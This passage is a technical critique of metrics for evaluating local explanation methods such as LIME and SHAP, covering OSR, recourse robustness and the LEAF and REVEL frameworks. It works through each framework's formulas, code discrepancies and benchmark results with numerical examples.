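OSR(x) = average of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖, over x̃ with |F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where a lower value is better. To produce the similar pictures, they train a separate image generator for each picture. They tested eight methods, mostly gradient-based and not including LIME, on accurate and inaccurate networks. An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently for the two kinds of network, while OSR kept the same order.

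Their criticism is sound, and the loan model supports it, but OSR only partly solves the problem. The applicants earning 49,900 and 50,100, each with three years at their address, have scores of 0.619 and 0.620, so OSR would treat them as similar and penalise an explainer for correctly giving them different slopes. OSR also uses raw differences, which gives better scores to any method whose numbers are always small, so a constant ranking does not prove objectivity. An explainer with constant weights would again have a perfect score.

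Kiourti and colleagues also apply their definition loosely. They set δ to 5, and a drop of 5 in F divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148 if the other scores stay the same. Their formula for training the generator penalises a picture until its score has dropped by δ, which pushes the outputs apart instead of keeping them close. The general idea was not new, since *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) describes earlier measures that take changes in the model's outputs or internal representations into account.

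### Advice that has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that robustness can conflict with usefulness. The proof concerns a user who wants recourse, meaning a change to the input that would improve the model's decision. An explanation is recourse sensitive if its weights point towards a change that the user can make and would find good enough. If no such change exists, any weights satisfy the definition. Robustness here requires only that the weights are a continuous function of the input.

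One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. In a simplified version, x is the person's brightness minus the background's, the site accepts the picture if x² ≥ 1, and the user can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.1 only an increase can succeed, so the weight must be positive, while at x = −0.1 only a decrease can succeed, so it must be negative. A continuous weight must therefore be zero somewhere between these points, where it gives the user no direction even though some change would succeed. LIME with raw features and evenly spread neighbours gives a weight of 2x, which is continuous but gives no direction at x = 0, where either direction would work.

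The general theorem makes mild assumptions. The user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and there is at least one output that the user would be unsatisfied to keep but satisfied to change to some other output. The possible inputs include a line segment longer than the user's reach, along which the user can move freely. When these assumptions hold, there is a continuous model for which no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

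The theorem does not cover every model. If f is linear, for instance, both properties can hold at once. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving users a set of explanations instead of one, so that a user at x = 0 could learn that both directions work.

### When instability counts against an explanation

If explanations of the same input vary between runs enough to change what the reader would conclude, that is always a flaw, because the variation doesn't come from the model. It matters little if two nearly equal features swap ranks and the reader can see both. Sampling more neighbours should reduce the variation, and removing the regularization penalty may also help if the kernel is narrow.

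Differences between the explanations of similar inputs count against them only if the model behaves the same way around both inputs. An evaluator can check this by reducing the sampling noise and then testing each input's surrogate on the other's neighbourhood. If both surrogates predict f equally well in both neighbourhoods, the model's behaviour there does not justify the difference in their weights. For applicants earning 49,000 and 51,000, with neighbourhoods of 1,000 on either side, the second applicant's surrogate would miss the whole effect of income on the first applicant's score. The weights should differ in that case, and the bank should tell each applicant the range over which their weights apply.

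## Are the measures built for local linear explanations consistent?

Most of the measures described so far apply to several kinds of explanation. Amparore and colleagues designed LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework), a set of measures only for local linear explanations, and proposed it as a standard for comparing these explanations. Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera objected in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* that LEAF's formulas are mathematically inconsistent and lead to biased conclusions. They proposed a replacement, REVEL (Robust Evaluation VEctorized Local-linear-explanation), in a preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2023. Several of their objections are correct, but others are wrong, and REVEL has inconsistencies of its own.

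Critics object to these measures for two kinds of reasons. Some formulas do not compute what their designers describe, which is an error whatever the explanation is for. Other formulas do, but the critics want to measure something else, so an alternative formula would serve a different purpose rather than fix an error.

The two frameworks cover the same five criteria:

| Criterion | LEAF | REVEL |
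|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 1 minus the gap between f(x) and g(x), or 0 if the gap exceeds 1 | 1 − ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ / C |
| Local fidelity | F1 on the labels of the neighbours | average of 1 − ‖f(z) − g(z)‖ / C over the neighbours |
| Repeat stability | average Jaccard index of the selected features | average cosine similarity of the importances, with or without a factor for their size |
| Conciseness | K, the number of features kept | Σ (1 − ‖vᵢ‖₁) / (F − 1) |
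| Prescriptivity | closeness of f to 1/2 at the nearest point where g = 1/2 | 1 − ‖f − g‖ / C after removing features until g's class changes |

F is the number of features, vᵢ lists the importance of feature i for each class, and C is the largest possible distance between two lists of class probabilities.

### From one output to several

In LEAF, f and g each return one number, such as the probability of approving a loan. In REVEL they return a probability for every class. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits l into probabilities with the softmax function:

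pⱼ = exp(lⱼ) / Σ exp(lₖ)

REVEL fits the linear surrogate to the logits and applies softmax to the surrogate's output as well, so the surrogate's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

A feature can affect a class's logit and its probability in opposite directions. Sevillano-García and colleagues give the example of a change that halves the logits 5, 3 and −2. The second class's logit falls from 3 to 1.5, but its probability rises from 12% to 26% because the first class's logit falls further. (They give the earlier probability as about 5%, which would be right for logits of 5, 2 and −2.) They define a feature's importance for a class as the geometric mean of the sizes of the two effects, with the sign of the effect on the logit.

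Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature with weights of 2 and 0 for two classes has exactly the same effect on the predictions as one with weights of 1 and −1. This definition nevertheless gives the two features different importances, and several REVEL scores depend on those importances.

REVEL's use of logits also restricts who can apply it, because LIME normally fits its surrogate to probabilities. Someone who has only probabilities can take their logarithms, since softmax turns these back into the original values. But a random forest may give a class a probability of exactly zero, which has no logarithm. Applying softmax directly to a surrogate fitted to probabilities distorts its output. If the model's probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 and the surrogate matched them perfectly, softmax would change the surrogate's values to about 0.6 and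 0.4, and it would score 0.90 for local concordance.

### Agreement at the input

Sevillano-García and colleagues object that LEAF's local concordance is not smooth and can give its worst score, 0, to disagreements that are not the worst possible. The second objection fails if g(x) lies between 0 and 1, as f(x) does, because the gap between them then can't exceed 1, and the score is 0 only if one output is 0 and the other is 1.

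However, a linear surrogate can return values outside that range. If f(x) = 0.9, surrogates that return −0.2 and −1.2 both score 0, although one is off by 1.1 and the other by 2.1. The score therefore loses information, but only about surrogates that a user would reject anyway.

For two classes, REVEL's formula is otherwise the same as LEAF's. Suppose f gives the classes probabilities p and 1 − p, and g gives them q and 1 − q. The absolute differences add up to 2|p − q|, and the largest possible total is 2, so the score is 1 − |p − q|. Using Euclidean distance instead multiplies both the total and its maximum by 1/√2, which leaves the score unchanged. REVEL's score therefore has the same sharp corner at p = q as LEAF's, and the objection about smoothness applies to both.

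Softmax prevents clipping but compresses large errors. Suppose the model's logit for one of two classes is 5 higher than for the other, a probability of 0.993. A surrogate that predicts a difference of 10 scores 0.9934, and one that predicts 50 scores 0.9933. The two surrogates are equally good for a reader who only wants probabilities, but a reader who compares weights can't see the fivefold difference between them from the scores.

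With more than two classes, the score depends on how the evaluator measures distance, and Sevillano-García and colleagues leave this choice open. Suppose there are four classes, and f splits its probability equally between the first two while g splits its probability equally between the other two. The score is 0 with the sum of absolute differences, 0.29 with Euclidean distance and 0.50 with the largest single difference. In ReVel, the framework's published code, the default for local concordance specifies the sum, but the function returns the largest single difference because the array has two dimensions. Local fidelity uses Euclidean distance, so the same pair of outputs scores 0.50 at the input and 0.29 at a neighbour, although the paper defines local fidelity as local concordance averaged over the neighbourhood.

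Neither framework's concordance score shows whether the surrogate and the model assign the same label. In the earlier loan example with three neighbours, f(5) = 0.46 and g(5) = 0.515, so the surrogate approves a loan that the model refuses, yet both frameworks give a score of 0.945. If f were 0.90 and g were 0.80, both would approve the loan, but the score would be lower, at 0.90. Sevillano-García and colleagues name mismatched classes as a reason for measuring concordance, so this is a flaw by their own standard. An evaluator can avoid it by reporting the two labels next to the score.

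LEAF computes local concordance from the K features the reader will see, while REVEL uses the whole surrogate, so only LEAF's version can detect the loss from shortening a list of SHAP contributions. In one of Amparore and colleagues' examples, the model's output was 0.72, but the surrogate reached only 0.67 with the four largest of ten SHAP contributions.

### Labels or probabilities?

LEAF measures local fidelity with F1. Sevillano-García and colleagues point out that F1 penalises almost perfect agreement near the threshold. If f gives a neighbour 0.51 and g gives it 0.49, F1 counts an error, although the outputs differ by only 0.02. In an extreme case, where f alternates between 0.51 and 0.49 over the neighbours and g does the reverse, F1 is 0 and REVEL's score is 0.98.

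F1 can also overstate how well g matches f. If f gives every neighbour 0.95 and g gives every neighbour 0.55, F1 is 1 and REVEL's score is 0.60. The objection to F1 is therefore right for someone who wants to know how well g reproduces the model's probabilities. But a bank with a threshold of 0.5 grants the loan at 0.51 and refuses it at 0.49, and an applicant may care about that difference more than any other. Here one framework measures agreement on decisions and the other measures agreement on probabilities.

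The other objection to F1 concerns imbalance. Most neighbours of x are likely to have the same label as x, so a surrogate can score well while ignoring the rest. Suppose f gives 95 of 100 neighbours a score of 0.9 and the other five a score of 0.3, and g gives all of them 0.9. The surrogate has found nothing that would lead to a refusal. The result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
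| F1, with approval as the positive class | 0.97 |
| F1, with refusal as the positive class | 0 |
| REVEL's local fidelity | 0.97 |
| R² without distance weights | −0.05 |

Swapping the class names changes F1 from nearly perfect to zero, which supports the objection. Sevillano-García and colleagues state that their score has no problem with imbalance, but this surrogate scores 0.97 on it. The score averages over the same 95 easy neighbours and, unlike R², does not compare g with a constant.

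REVEL's local fidelity also depends on the neighbourhood, like every measure of this kind, and ReVel's default neighbourhood is very narrow, with one neighbour per feature, made by removing only that feature. For example, a model might give a picture a 0.9 probability of showing a wolf if at least one of two patches is present, and 0.1 if both are missing. Removing one patch at a time never changes the output, so a surrogate that returns 0.9 for every picture, with zero weight on both patches, gets perfect scores for local concordance and local fidelity. ReVel's prescriptivity measure detects the mistake because its code keeps removing patches until both are gone. The surrogate then still returns 0.9 while the model returns 0.1, which gives a prescriptivity score of 0.2.

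### Same features, opposite signs

To measure repeat stability, LEAF runs the explainer several times on one input and averages the Jaccard index of every pair of feature lists. Sevillano-García and colleagues object that the index ignores the size and sign of the weights. Suppose one run gives two features weights of +0.4 and −0.3, and the next gives them −0.4 and +0.3. The lists contain the same two features, so the Jaccard index is 1, but the explanations contradict each other completely. Their cosine similarity is

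(−0.16 − 0.09) / (0.5 · 0.5) = −1

The index can also exaggerate a trivial change. Suppose two runs both give the first two features weights of 0.50 and 0.30. One run also gives a third feature a weight of 0.02, while the other gives that weight to a fourth feature instead. The lists share two of four features, so the index is 0.5, even though the cosine similarity is 0.999.

This objection holds for anyone who reads the weights. Amparore and colleagues acknowledged that their definition ignores the weights and suggested refining it. A reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* (2021), the public record of LEAF's peer review, thought the limitation was more serious than they implied, because a method could reverse its ranking of the features and still get a high score. The reviewer suggested rank-biased overlap, a way of comparing ranked lists, as a possible improvement.

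The Jaccard index also depends on K, as Sevillano-García and colleagues note. With ten features, two lists of four chosen at random have an average index of 0.27, while two random lists of eight average 0.67. If K equals ten and every weight is non-zero, the index is always 1. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean that lists of four are fairly stable or that lists of eight overlap little more than random ones would.

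REVEL offers two replacements. One is the cosine similarity of the importances, which takes account of their signs and relative sizes. The other multiplies the cosine similarity by a factor meant to take account of overall size:

1 − | ‖A‖ − ‖B‖ | / max(‖A‖, ‖B‖)

Here A and B contain the importances from two runs. In the paper, however, each run's importances are first divided by the largest of them, and this removes the overall size that the factor should measure. If one run gives two features importances of 0.4 and 0.3 and another gives them 4 and 3, both become 1 and 0.75, and the similarity is perfect. ReVel skips the division, so the code gives a different answer. The code's documentation describes yet another formula, with the length of the difference between A and B in place of the difference between their lengths:

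| Importances in two runs | Formula in the paper | Code | Formula in the code's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) and (4, 3) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The lower end of the scale is also a problem. Sevillano-García and colleagues write that the score can be negative, which would indicate contradictory explanations, and that it reaches its minimum in the worst case. Two explanations can point in opposite directions, but a third cannot be opposite to both. Suppose half of all runs give (+0.4, −0.3) and the other half give (−0.4, +0.3). Two independent runs then give identical explanations half the time and opposite ones the other half, so their expected cosine similarity is 0.

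The expected value cannot be negative. If each explanation is scaled to length 1, the expected cosine similarity of two independent runs equals the squared length of the average explanation, which is at least 0. The same lower limit applies to the version with the size factor. A sample of five runs can produce a negative average over its ten pairs, but no lower than −0.25. A user who expects −1 when a method's explanations keep changing direction between runs would therefore misread a score near 0.

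ReVel raises the score further by including each explanation's comparison with itself, which always gives 1. Five runs produce ten pairs of different runs and five self-comparisons. If the ten pairs average 0.70, ReVel reports 0.80, and it cannot report less than 0.17 however unstable the method is. LEAF's definition, taken literally, also includes self-comparisons, but with Amparore and colleagues' 50 runs they add at most 0.04 to the score.

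LEAF also shares the weakness noted earlier for REVEL, that any deterministic method gets a perfect score.

### When a score for brevity falls below zero

LEAF treats conciseness as a limit K that the evaluator chooses. LIME and SHAP must each explain the prediction with their K most important features. Sevillano-García and colleagues object that this is a constraint rather than a measure, and that it prevents a method from showing that one decision depended on more features than another. This describes LEAF accurately, but a fixed K is useful for comparing two methods at the same length.

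REVEL scores conciseness from the importances. It divides them all by the largest one, ignores their signs, and adds up each feature's importances over the classes to obtain ‖vᵢ‖₁. The score is

Σ (1 − ‖vᵢ‖₁) / (F − 1)

This works as intended for a single column of importances. The score is 1 if one feature has an importance of 1 and the rest have 0, and it is 0 if every feature has an importance of 1.

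With several classes the formula fails, because ‖vᵢ‖₁ can exceed 1. Take three features and two classes, and let every feature have a logit weight of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. All six importances have the same size, so each becomes 1 and each ‖vᵢ‖₁ is 2. The score is

3 · (1 − 2) / 2 = −1.5

With 64 image patches and ten classes, the score can fall to about −9.1. But the journal article states that it runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of classes, a claim the 2022 preprint did not make. This is an error in the formula, unrelated to purpose.

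The score also depends on the irrelevant constant in the logits. If we replace the weights +1 and −1 with +2 and 0 for all three features, and adjust the surrogate's constants to match, the probabilities stay the same for every input, but only one class now has non-zero importances. Each ‖vᵢ‖₁ is then 1, and the score rises from −1.5 to 0.

ReVel corrects the range by dividing the Euclidean length of each vᵢ by the largest of these lengths, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. In the example with three features, both versions of the weights give 0. But the constant still affects the score if it differs between features. If a surrogate has two features, each with weights of 1 and 0, ReVel's conciseness is 0. Once the constants are adjusted for the input, changing the second feature's weights to 2.5 and 1.5 has no effect on the probabilities, even when that feature is removed, yet the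 score becomes 0.5. An evaluator could prevent this by subtracting each feature's average weight over the classes before computing the importances.

Even with a correct range, the score measures how concentrated the importances are, not how many features the reader has to consider. Suppose one explanation with ten features has one importance of 1 and nine of 0.1, and another has one of 1, one of 0.9 and eight of 0. With one value per feature, both score 0.90, although the reader has to consider ten features in the first and only two in the second. LEAF's K distinguishes them. Sevillano-García and colleagues also accept that the highest score isn't always best. For a picture, they would like an explanation to dismiss large areas, but not to attribute the whole decision to a single pixel.

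### The nearest change that would alter the decision

Amparore and colleagues introduced prescriptivity to measure how well an explanation shows what to change in the input to change the model's decision. LEAF looks for the smallest change h that brings the surrogate g to its decision boundary, g(x + h) = 1/2, and then checks whether the model's output f(x + h) is also close to 1/2.

The change can be derived in three steps. Because g is linear with weights w, moving by h changes its output by w·h, so w·h has to equal 1/2 − g(x). Any part of h at right angles to w would make h longer without changing w·h, so the shortest h is a multiple of w. The multiple that gives the right output is (1/2 − g(x)) / ‖w‖², and therefore

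h = (1/2 − g(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

Amparore and colleagues print a different equation:

hᵢ = (1/2 − g(x)) · wᵢ⁻¹

Most readers would take wᵢ⁻¹ to mean 1/wᵢ, which makes the equation wrong. Suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.4 and g(x) = 0.7, so the output has to fall by 0.2. The correct h is (−0.24, −0.32), which brings g to 0.5. The reciprocals give (−0.67, −0.50), which brings g to 0.3, because each feature supplies the whole required change. With K features, the output would move K times as far as it should, and a feature with zero weight would have to change by an infinite amount.

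The printed equation works only if the inverse means the pseudo-inverse of the whole list of weights, whose entries are wᵢ/‖w‖². LEAF's results suggest that the software uses the pseudo-inverse. In an example with three selected features, the model's output fell from 0.81 to about 0.49, which is close to the boundary. Using the reciprocal of each weight would probably have moved the output far past it. Sevillano-García and colleagues describe h as the closest projection and do not mention the discrepancy.

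They also leave out a difficulty with units. The shortest change depends on the scale of each feature. Suppose a surrogate for the earlier loan model is

g = 0.1 · income + 0.04 · years

with income in units of 10,000, and an applicant with an income of 30,000 and three years at her address scores 0.42. The shortest change is then about 6,900 more income and 0.28 more years. If income is in single units instead, its weight is 0.00001, and the shortest change is two more years and practically no extra income. Both changes bring the model to 0.5, so both get full marks, but they amount to different advice. Putting the features on a common scale first makes the result independent of the units, though someone still has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year.

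### Objections to the boundary

Sevillano-García and colleagues doubt whether only the worst disagreement gives a prescriptivity of 0 in LEAF, and whether a score of 0 is possible at all. LEAF's formula is

1 − |f(x + h) − y| / max(y, 1 − y)

where y is the value of g at the boundary, normally 1/2. Since f lies between 0 and 1, its distance from y is at most max(y, 1 − y). The score therefore stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, and it is 0 exactly when f is as far from the boundary as it can be. This objection is mistaken.

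The objection about several classes is correct. Suppose a model gives a picture probabilities of 0.5 for wolf, 0.25 for husky and 0.25 for fox. The probability of wolf is at LEAF's boundary, but wolf is still twice as likely as either alternative, and the label would not change if its probability fell a little. Changing y doesn't help, because the point where the label changes depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With three classes, the label is wolf at 0.36 if the others have 0.32 each, but husky if wolf has 0.45 and husky has 0.50.

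Amparore and colleagues had limited their experiments to two classes and noted that LIME and SHAP usually split a problem with several classes into a series of yes-or-no problems. A boundary of 1/2 is sensible for the question "wolf or not?", because at that point wolf is as likely as all the other classes together, but it is the wrong boundary for someone who wants to know when the model's label would change. A reviewer in PeerJ's record had already raised both the fixed threshold and the single output, but expected the definition to be easy to generalise.

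LEAF's method also needs features that can take intermediate values. If g = 0.1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ and both image patches are present, the nearest boundary point has x₁ = 0.41 and x₂ = 0.65. Sevillano-García and colleagues point out that no such combination exists when a patch is either present or absent.

REVEL instead removes the features that most favour the predicted class, one at a time, until the surrogate predicts a different class. Removing features suits images, but it can't represent a change such as a higher income or another year at the same address. Each framework's method therefore fits one kind of data.

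Sevillano-García and colleagues describe the result of these removals as the closest neighbour with a different class, but it may not be. Suppose a surrogate has the following logits:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total with both features | 7 | 5.5 |

The surrogate predicts class A. Feature 1 has the greater importance for A, so REVEL removes it first. That leaves A's logit at 1 and B's at 0.5, so the surrogate still predicts A and REVEL has to remove feature 2 as well. Removing only feature 2 would have changed the prediction, leaving A at 6 and B at 6.5. The order is wrong because feature 1 adds a large amount to both logits, and only the difference between them affects the prediction. Ranking the features by how much they favour A over B would put feature 2 first.

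Sometimes removing features cannot change the class, for example when the surrogate's constants favour A and so does every feature. The paper does not define a score for this case. ReVel removes every feature and scores the result as if the class had changed.

### Does the recipe work?

A more basic flaw is that neither prescriptivity score depends on whether the model's decision changed. An applicant who follows LEAF's advice might bring f to 0.48 and be refused, with a prescriptivity of 0.96. Another might bring f to 0.90 and get the loan, with a prescriptivity of 0.20. Amparore and colleagues count overshooting as a fault because they want to know whether the surrogate's boundary is in the right place. The score is reasonable for that purpose, but it does not measure how well the advice works.

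REVEL's version measures how closely f and g agree after the removals, with a similar result. Suppose the surrogate's probability for wolf has fallen to 0.45. If the model's probability is 0.55, the label has not changed, but the score is 0.90. If it is 0.05, the label has changed decisively, but the score is only 0.60. A more direct measure of success would be the share of inputs for which the proposed change alters the model's decision. This measure would need a limit on the size of the change, because otherwise an explanation could score well through very large changes.

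Amparore and colleagues also acknowledge that the point x + h may be unlike any real input, and that moving to it changes only the model's prediction, not the real-world outcome. REVEL's change of method does not avoid the problem of unrealistic inputs, because removing patches from a picture can produce them too.

### Can users compare the scores?

Readers may be inclined to compare scores between 0 and 1 even when they measure different things. According to PeerJ, a reviewer asked Amparore and colleagues whether higher prescriptivity than local fidelity meant that a surrogate was more accurate at the boundary than near the input. LEAF's formulas do not support that conclusion. If f and g differ by 0.1, LEAF's local concordance falls by 0.1 but its prescriptivity falls by 0.2, because the prescriptivity formula divides the difference by 1/2. F1 may not change, or may fall to 0 if every neighbour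 is near the threshold.

REVEL is better in this respect because it uses the same formula for local concordance, local fidelity and prescriptivity. If the evaluator also uses the same distance for all three, which the code does not do by default, a score of 0.9 represents the same average gap for each measure.

Sevillano-García and colleagues go further and state that REVEL's scores show how good an explanation is in absolute terms, as well as how it compares with others. This seems doubtful, because the surrogate that returned 0.9 for every loan had a local fidelity of 0.97. A score of 0.97 therefore can't be good in itself, and a user would at least need to know the score of a constant surrogate on the same neighbours.

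The REVEL paper compares its framework with LEAF only in theory, on the grounds that the two frameworks' measurements are unrelated. But with two classes, their formulas for local concordance are identical whenever LIME's surrogate g stays between 0 and 1. Even where the formulas differ, both frameworks can score the same LIME runs, at least on problems with two classes. Theory can prove that a score may saturate or miss a reversed sign, but only an experiment can show how often g leaves the range from 0 to 1, or how often two runs select the same features with opposite signs.

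## What did those measures find for LIME and SHAP?

Experiments with these measures have not shown either method to be generally better. In LEAF's tests on tabular data (2021), SHAP did better than LIME on most measures when there were ten features, but it lost much of its advantage when there were more. In REVEL's tests on images (2022), LIME did better overall, although SHAP was more stable.

### One prediction about caffeine

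Amparore and colleagues first tested LIME and SHAP on a single prediction. A random forest had used ten features based on personality traits to estimate a 0.72 probability that a person frequently consumed caffeine. They ran each method 50 times and kept the four most important features (K = 4). LIME used 5,000 neighbours, and SHAP could use up to 5,000 sets of features.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
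| Local fidelity (F1) | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Selected features | varied between runs | the same in every run |
| Prescriptivity | lower | higher |

SHAP's concordance agrees with the other figures. Its shortened explanation adds up to 0.67, 0.05 below the forest's output, so the score should be about 0.95. LIME's score of 0.78 means its surrogate's output differed from the forest's by 0.22 on average. If the surrogate's output was too low, it averaged about 0.50, which is the decision threshold, and some of the 50 explanations may have been for the wrong label.

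The fidelity scores are harder to interpret. If the forest put 62% of the neighbours in the "frequent" class, a surrogate that put all of them there would have an F1 of 0.76, the same as LIME's.

LEAF may also have lowered SHAP's score by the way it turns SHAP contributions into a surrogate, which is to divide each contribution by the feature's distance from its average. If a feature contributes 0.05 and lies a tenth of a standard deviation above its average, its weight is 0.5 per standard deviation. The surrogate's output then shifts by 0.5 for a neighbour one standard deviation away, even if the forest's output hardly changes. Amparore and colleagues judged SHAP the better method overall for this prediction, and acknowledged that local fidelity could be biased towards LIME.

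### When SHAP has to sample

They then explained 100 inputs from each of four datasets, again 50 times each. For each dataset they trained six classifiers: a linear model, a logistic model, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a small neural network and a support vector classifier, whose boundaries can curve sharply.

SHAP was perfectly stable on the drug data because ten features form only 1,024 sets, and it could evaluate them all. It had to sample sets on the other three datasets, and its explanations varied between runs. The table shows how quickly the number of sets exceeds a budget of 5,000. The last column gives the average Jaccard index of two random lists of four features.

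| Dataset | Features | Possible sets | Share covered by 5,000 | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 10 | 1,024 | all | 0.27 |
| Heart risk | 15 | 32,768 | 15% | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.1 billion | 0.0005% | 0.08 |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | about 10⁸⁴ | almost none | 0.01 |

Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general. They found SHAP's average stability slightly higher, but that average includes the drug data, where SHAP could not score below 1. Honegger had earlier found that SHAP always repeated its explanations for one model of house prices, but the results from Amparore and colleagues show that this does not hold for every dataset.

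Random lists overlap less when there are more features to choose from, so a given stability score is also harder to reach on the arrhythmia data than on the drug data. Comparing LIME with SHAP on the same dataset avoids this problem.

SHAP's local concordance was also limited on the three larger tables, and Amparore and colleagues link this to sampling. Shortening the list of contributions seems a more important cause, because KernelExplainer makes the full set add up to the model's output even when it samples.

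### The easiest models to explain

The results depended as much on the classifier as on the method. On the drug data, LIME was highly stable only for the linear and logistic models, and its stability for them rose with K. LIME's concordance was low for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the neural network and the support vector classifier at every K tested, while SHAP's concordance rose with K for all six classifiers. Local fidelity was high only for the linear and logistic models and, with LIME, the random forest. Prescriptivity was poor for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the neural network and the support vector classifier with both methods.

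Amparore and colleagues suggest that developers use such results to choose a model. On the drug data, that could lead them to choose a much less accurate one. The linear and logistic models had the best explanations, but they classified only 58% and 59% of new cases correctly, compared with 79% for the random forest, 90% for the neural network and 93% for the support vector classifier. On the breast cancer data, explanation quality and accuracy did not conflict, because the logistic model was right 98.6% of the time and no other model did better.

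Amparore and colleagues varied the number of neurons and layers in networks trained on the heart-risk data and explained 500 predictions with K = 4. Explanations generally became less stable as the networks became more nonlinear, but some simple networks also had unstable explanations. Stability differed little between correct and incorrect predictions.

### What happened when the patches got smaller

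*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* used pictures instead of tables. Sevillano-García and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, on two collections of small colour photographs (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100), one of clothing (FashionMNIST) and one of handwritten characters (EMNIST). The network's accuracy ranged from 82% to 95%. They divided each picture into equal squares, replaced some with grey, and produced five explanations per picture.

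As the number of patches increased, local concordance and local fidelity rose, while prescriptivity and repeat stability fell. More patches give the surrogate more weights to fit, which helps it match the network at the input. But they also bring the neighbours closer to the original picture, as Sevillano-García and colleagues point out, so fidelity rises partly because the test is easier.

Their sampling procedure shows how large this effect can be. For LIME, they drew the number of patches to remove from an exponential distribution with mean σ and rounded it down, regardless of how many patches the picture had. With σ = 8, this gives:

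| Patches in the picture | Average share greyed out | Neighbours with at least half greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41% | 37% |
| 64 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 3% | 1 in 9 million |

The same numbers help explain the fall in prescriptivity. If REVEL has to remove half the picture before the surrogate's class changes, a surrogate with 16 patches has been trained on many such neighbours, while one with 256 has almost certainly been trained on none and has to extrapolate.

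Running the network 800 times instead of 100 improved LIME's stability and local fidelity but hardly changed its concordance or prescriptivity. Sevillano-García and colleagues chose 64 patches and 800 runs to compare LIME with SHAP. The original pictures were 28 or 32 pixels wide, so each patch covered about four by four original pixels. They note that the best number of patches could differ for pictures with other resolutions.

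### Was SHAP too local?

The comparison included LIME with σ from 2 to 8 and two versions of SHAP. "Global" SHAP used pictures with any number of patches removed, while "local" SHAP used only pictures close to the original. Increasing σ lowered LIME's concordance and local fidelity. This is expected because the share of unaltered pictures in LIME's sample falls from 39% at σ = 2 to 12% at σ = 8.

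SHAP's concordance was similar to LIME's at σ between 2 and 4, but its local fidelity was worse than LIME's at σ = 4. Local SHAP had clearly lower prescriptivity than LIME, and global SHAP had slightly lower. Both versions were more stable than LIME, although 800 runs cover almost none of the possible sets of 64 patches. This stability result differs from LEAF's conclusion about larger tables, but REVEL compares weights while LEAF compares lists of features, and the two studies also used different data and models.

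Sevillano-García and colleagues concluded that LIME behaves better than SHAP on these pictures because SHAP concentrates too much on the input. That may be true of local SHAP but does not fit global SHAP. By their sampling formula, about half of global SHAP's neighbours have more than half of their patches greyed out, compared with under 2% of LIME's even at σ = 8. Global SHAP may have done worse because it used so many runs on nearly empty pictures, which they describe as uninformative.

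Both versions differ slightly from the SHAP of the 2017 paper. Local SHAP leaves out the sets with few features present, but Shapley values depend on those sets. Both versions also fit a ridge regression to a sample, as LIME does, and this does not guarantee agreement with the network at the input. The results therefore apply to these implementations, and a user of the standard SHAP package might get different results.

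In *X-SHIELD*, Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2024) later used REVEL to compare models instead of explanation methods. They trained networks to give similar outputs when the least important patches of a picture were hidden. They then evaluated the networks with LIME, using 64 patches, 1,000 neighbours and ten explanations for each of 300 test pictures per dataset, and reported better explanations overall. But the training and the evaluation both hid patches from the same 64-patch grid. A network trained to ignore missing patches leaves a surrogate less to fit, so higher fidelity is to be expected. Such a network may still be what a developer wants, provided it has not simply adapted to the test.

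### A benchmark with a reversed scale

In *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022), Naretto, Bodria and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with several other methods. For tabular data, they used three datasets, on income, credit and reoffending. They used three models for each dataset and explained 50 records per model.

They measured fidelity as the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model predict the same label. For faithfulness, they removed features in order of importance and calculated how well the importances correlated with the effect on the model. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

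| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.42 |

LIME had higher fidelity for all nine models, and SHAP had higher faithfulness for eight of them. The fidelity scores again favour LIME, because Naretto and colleagues scored LIME's surrogate on the neighbours it was fitted to. SHAP has no such surrogate, so they had to build a simple model from its explanations.

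Their conclusion about stability appears to be backwards. They used Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure, for which a low value means high robustness, but they describe higher values as better and therefore rank SHAP above LIME. On the usual reading, LIME was more robust for six of the nine models, though two of the differences were very small. The same mistake affects their main result, that rule-based methods are the most stable, since those methods usually had by far the highest values.

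Other figures also look wrong. LIME's stability for one type of model is identical on two different datasets, at 2.49 with a standard deviation of 9.91. For another model, LIME's fidelity has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.32, but a score between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.20. The averages may be sound, but someone would need to rerun the benchmark before relying on small differences.

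On pictures, whether LIME or SHAP scored better depended on the dataset. The deletion test blacks out the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important first, and a lower score is better because the model should fail sooner. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did better on handwritten digits, scoring 0.182 to LIME's 0.388, but LIME did better on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, scoring 0.051 to DeepSHAP's 0.098. Naretto and colleagues found no statistically significant winner among the 11 methods they tried on pictures.

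### Does the software still behave this way?

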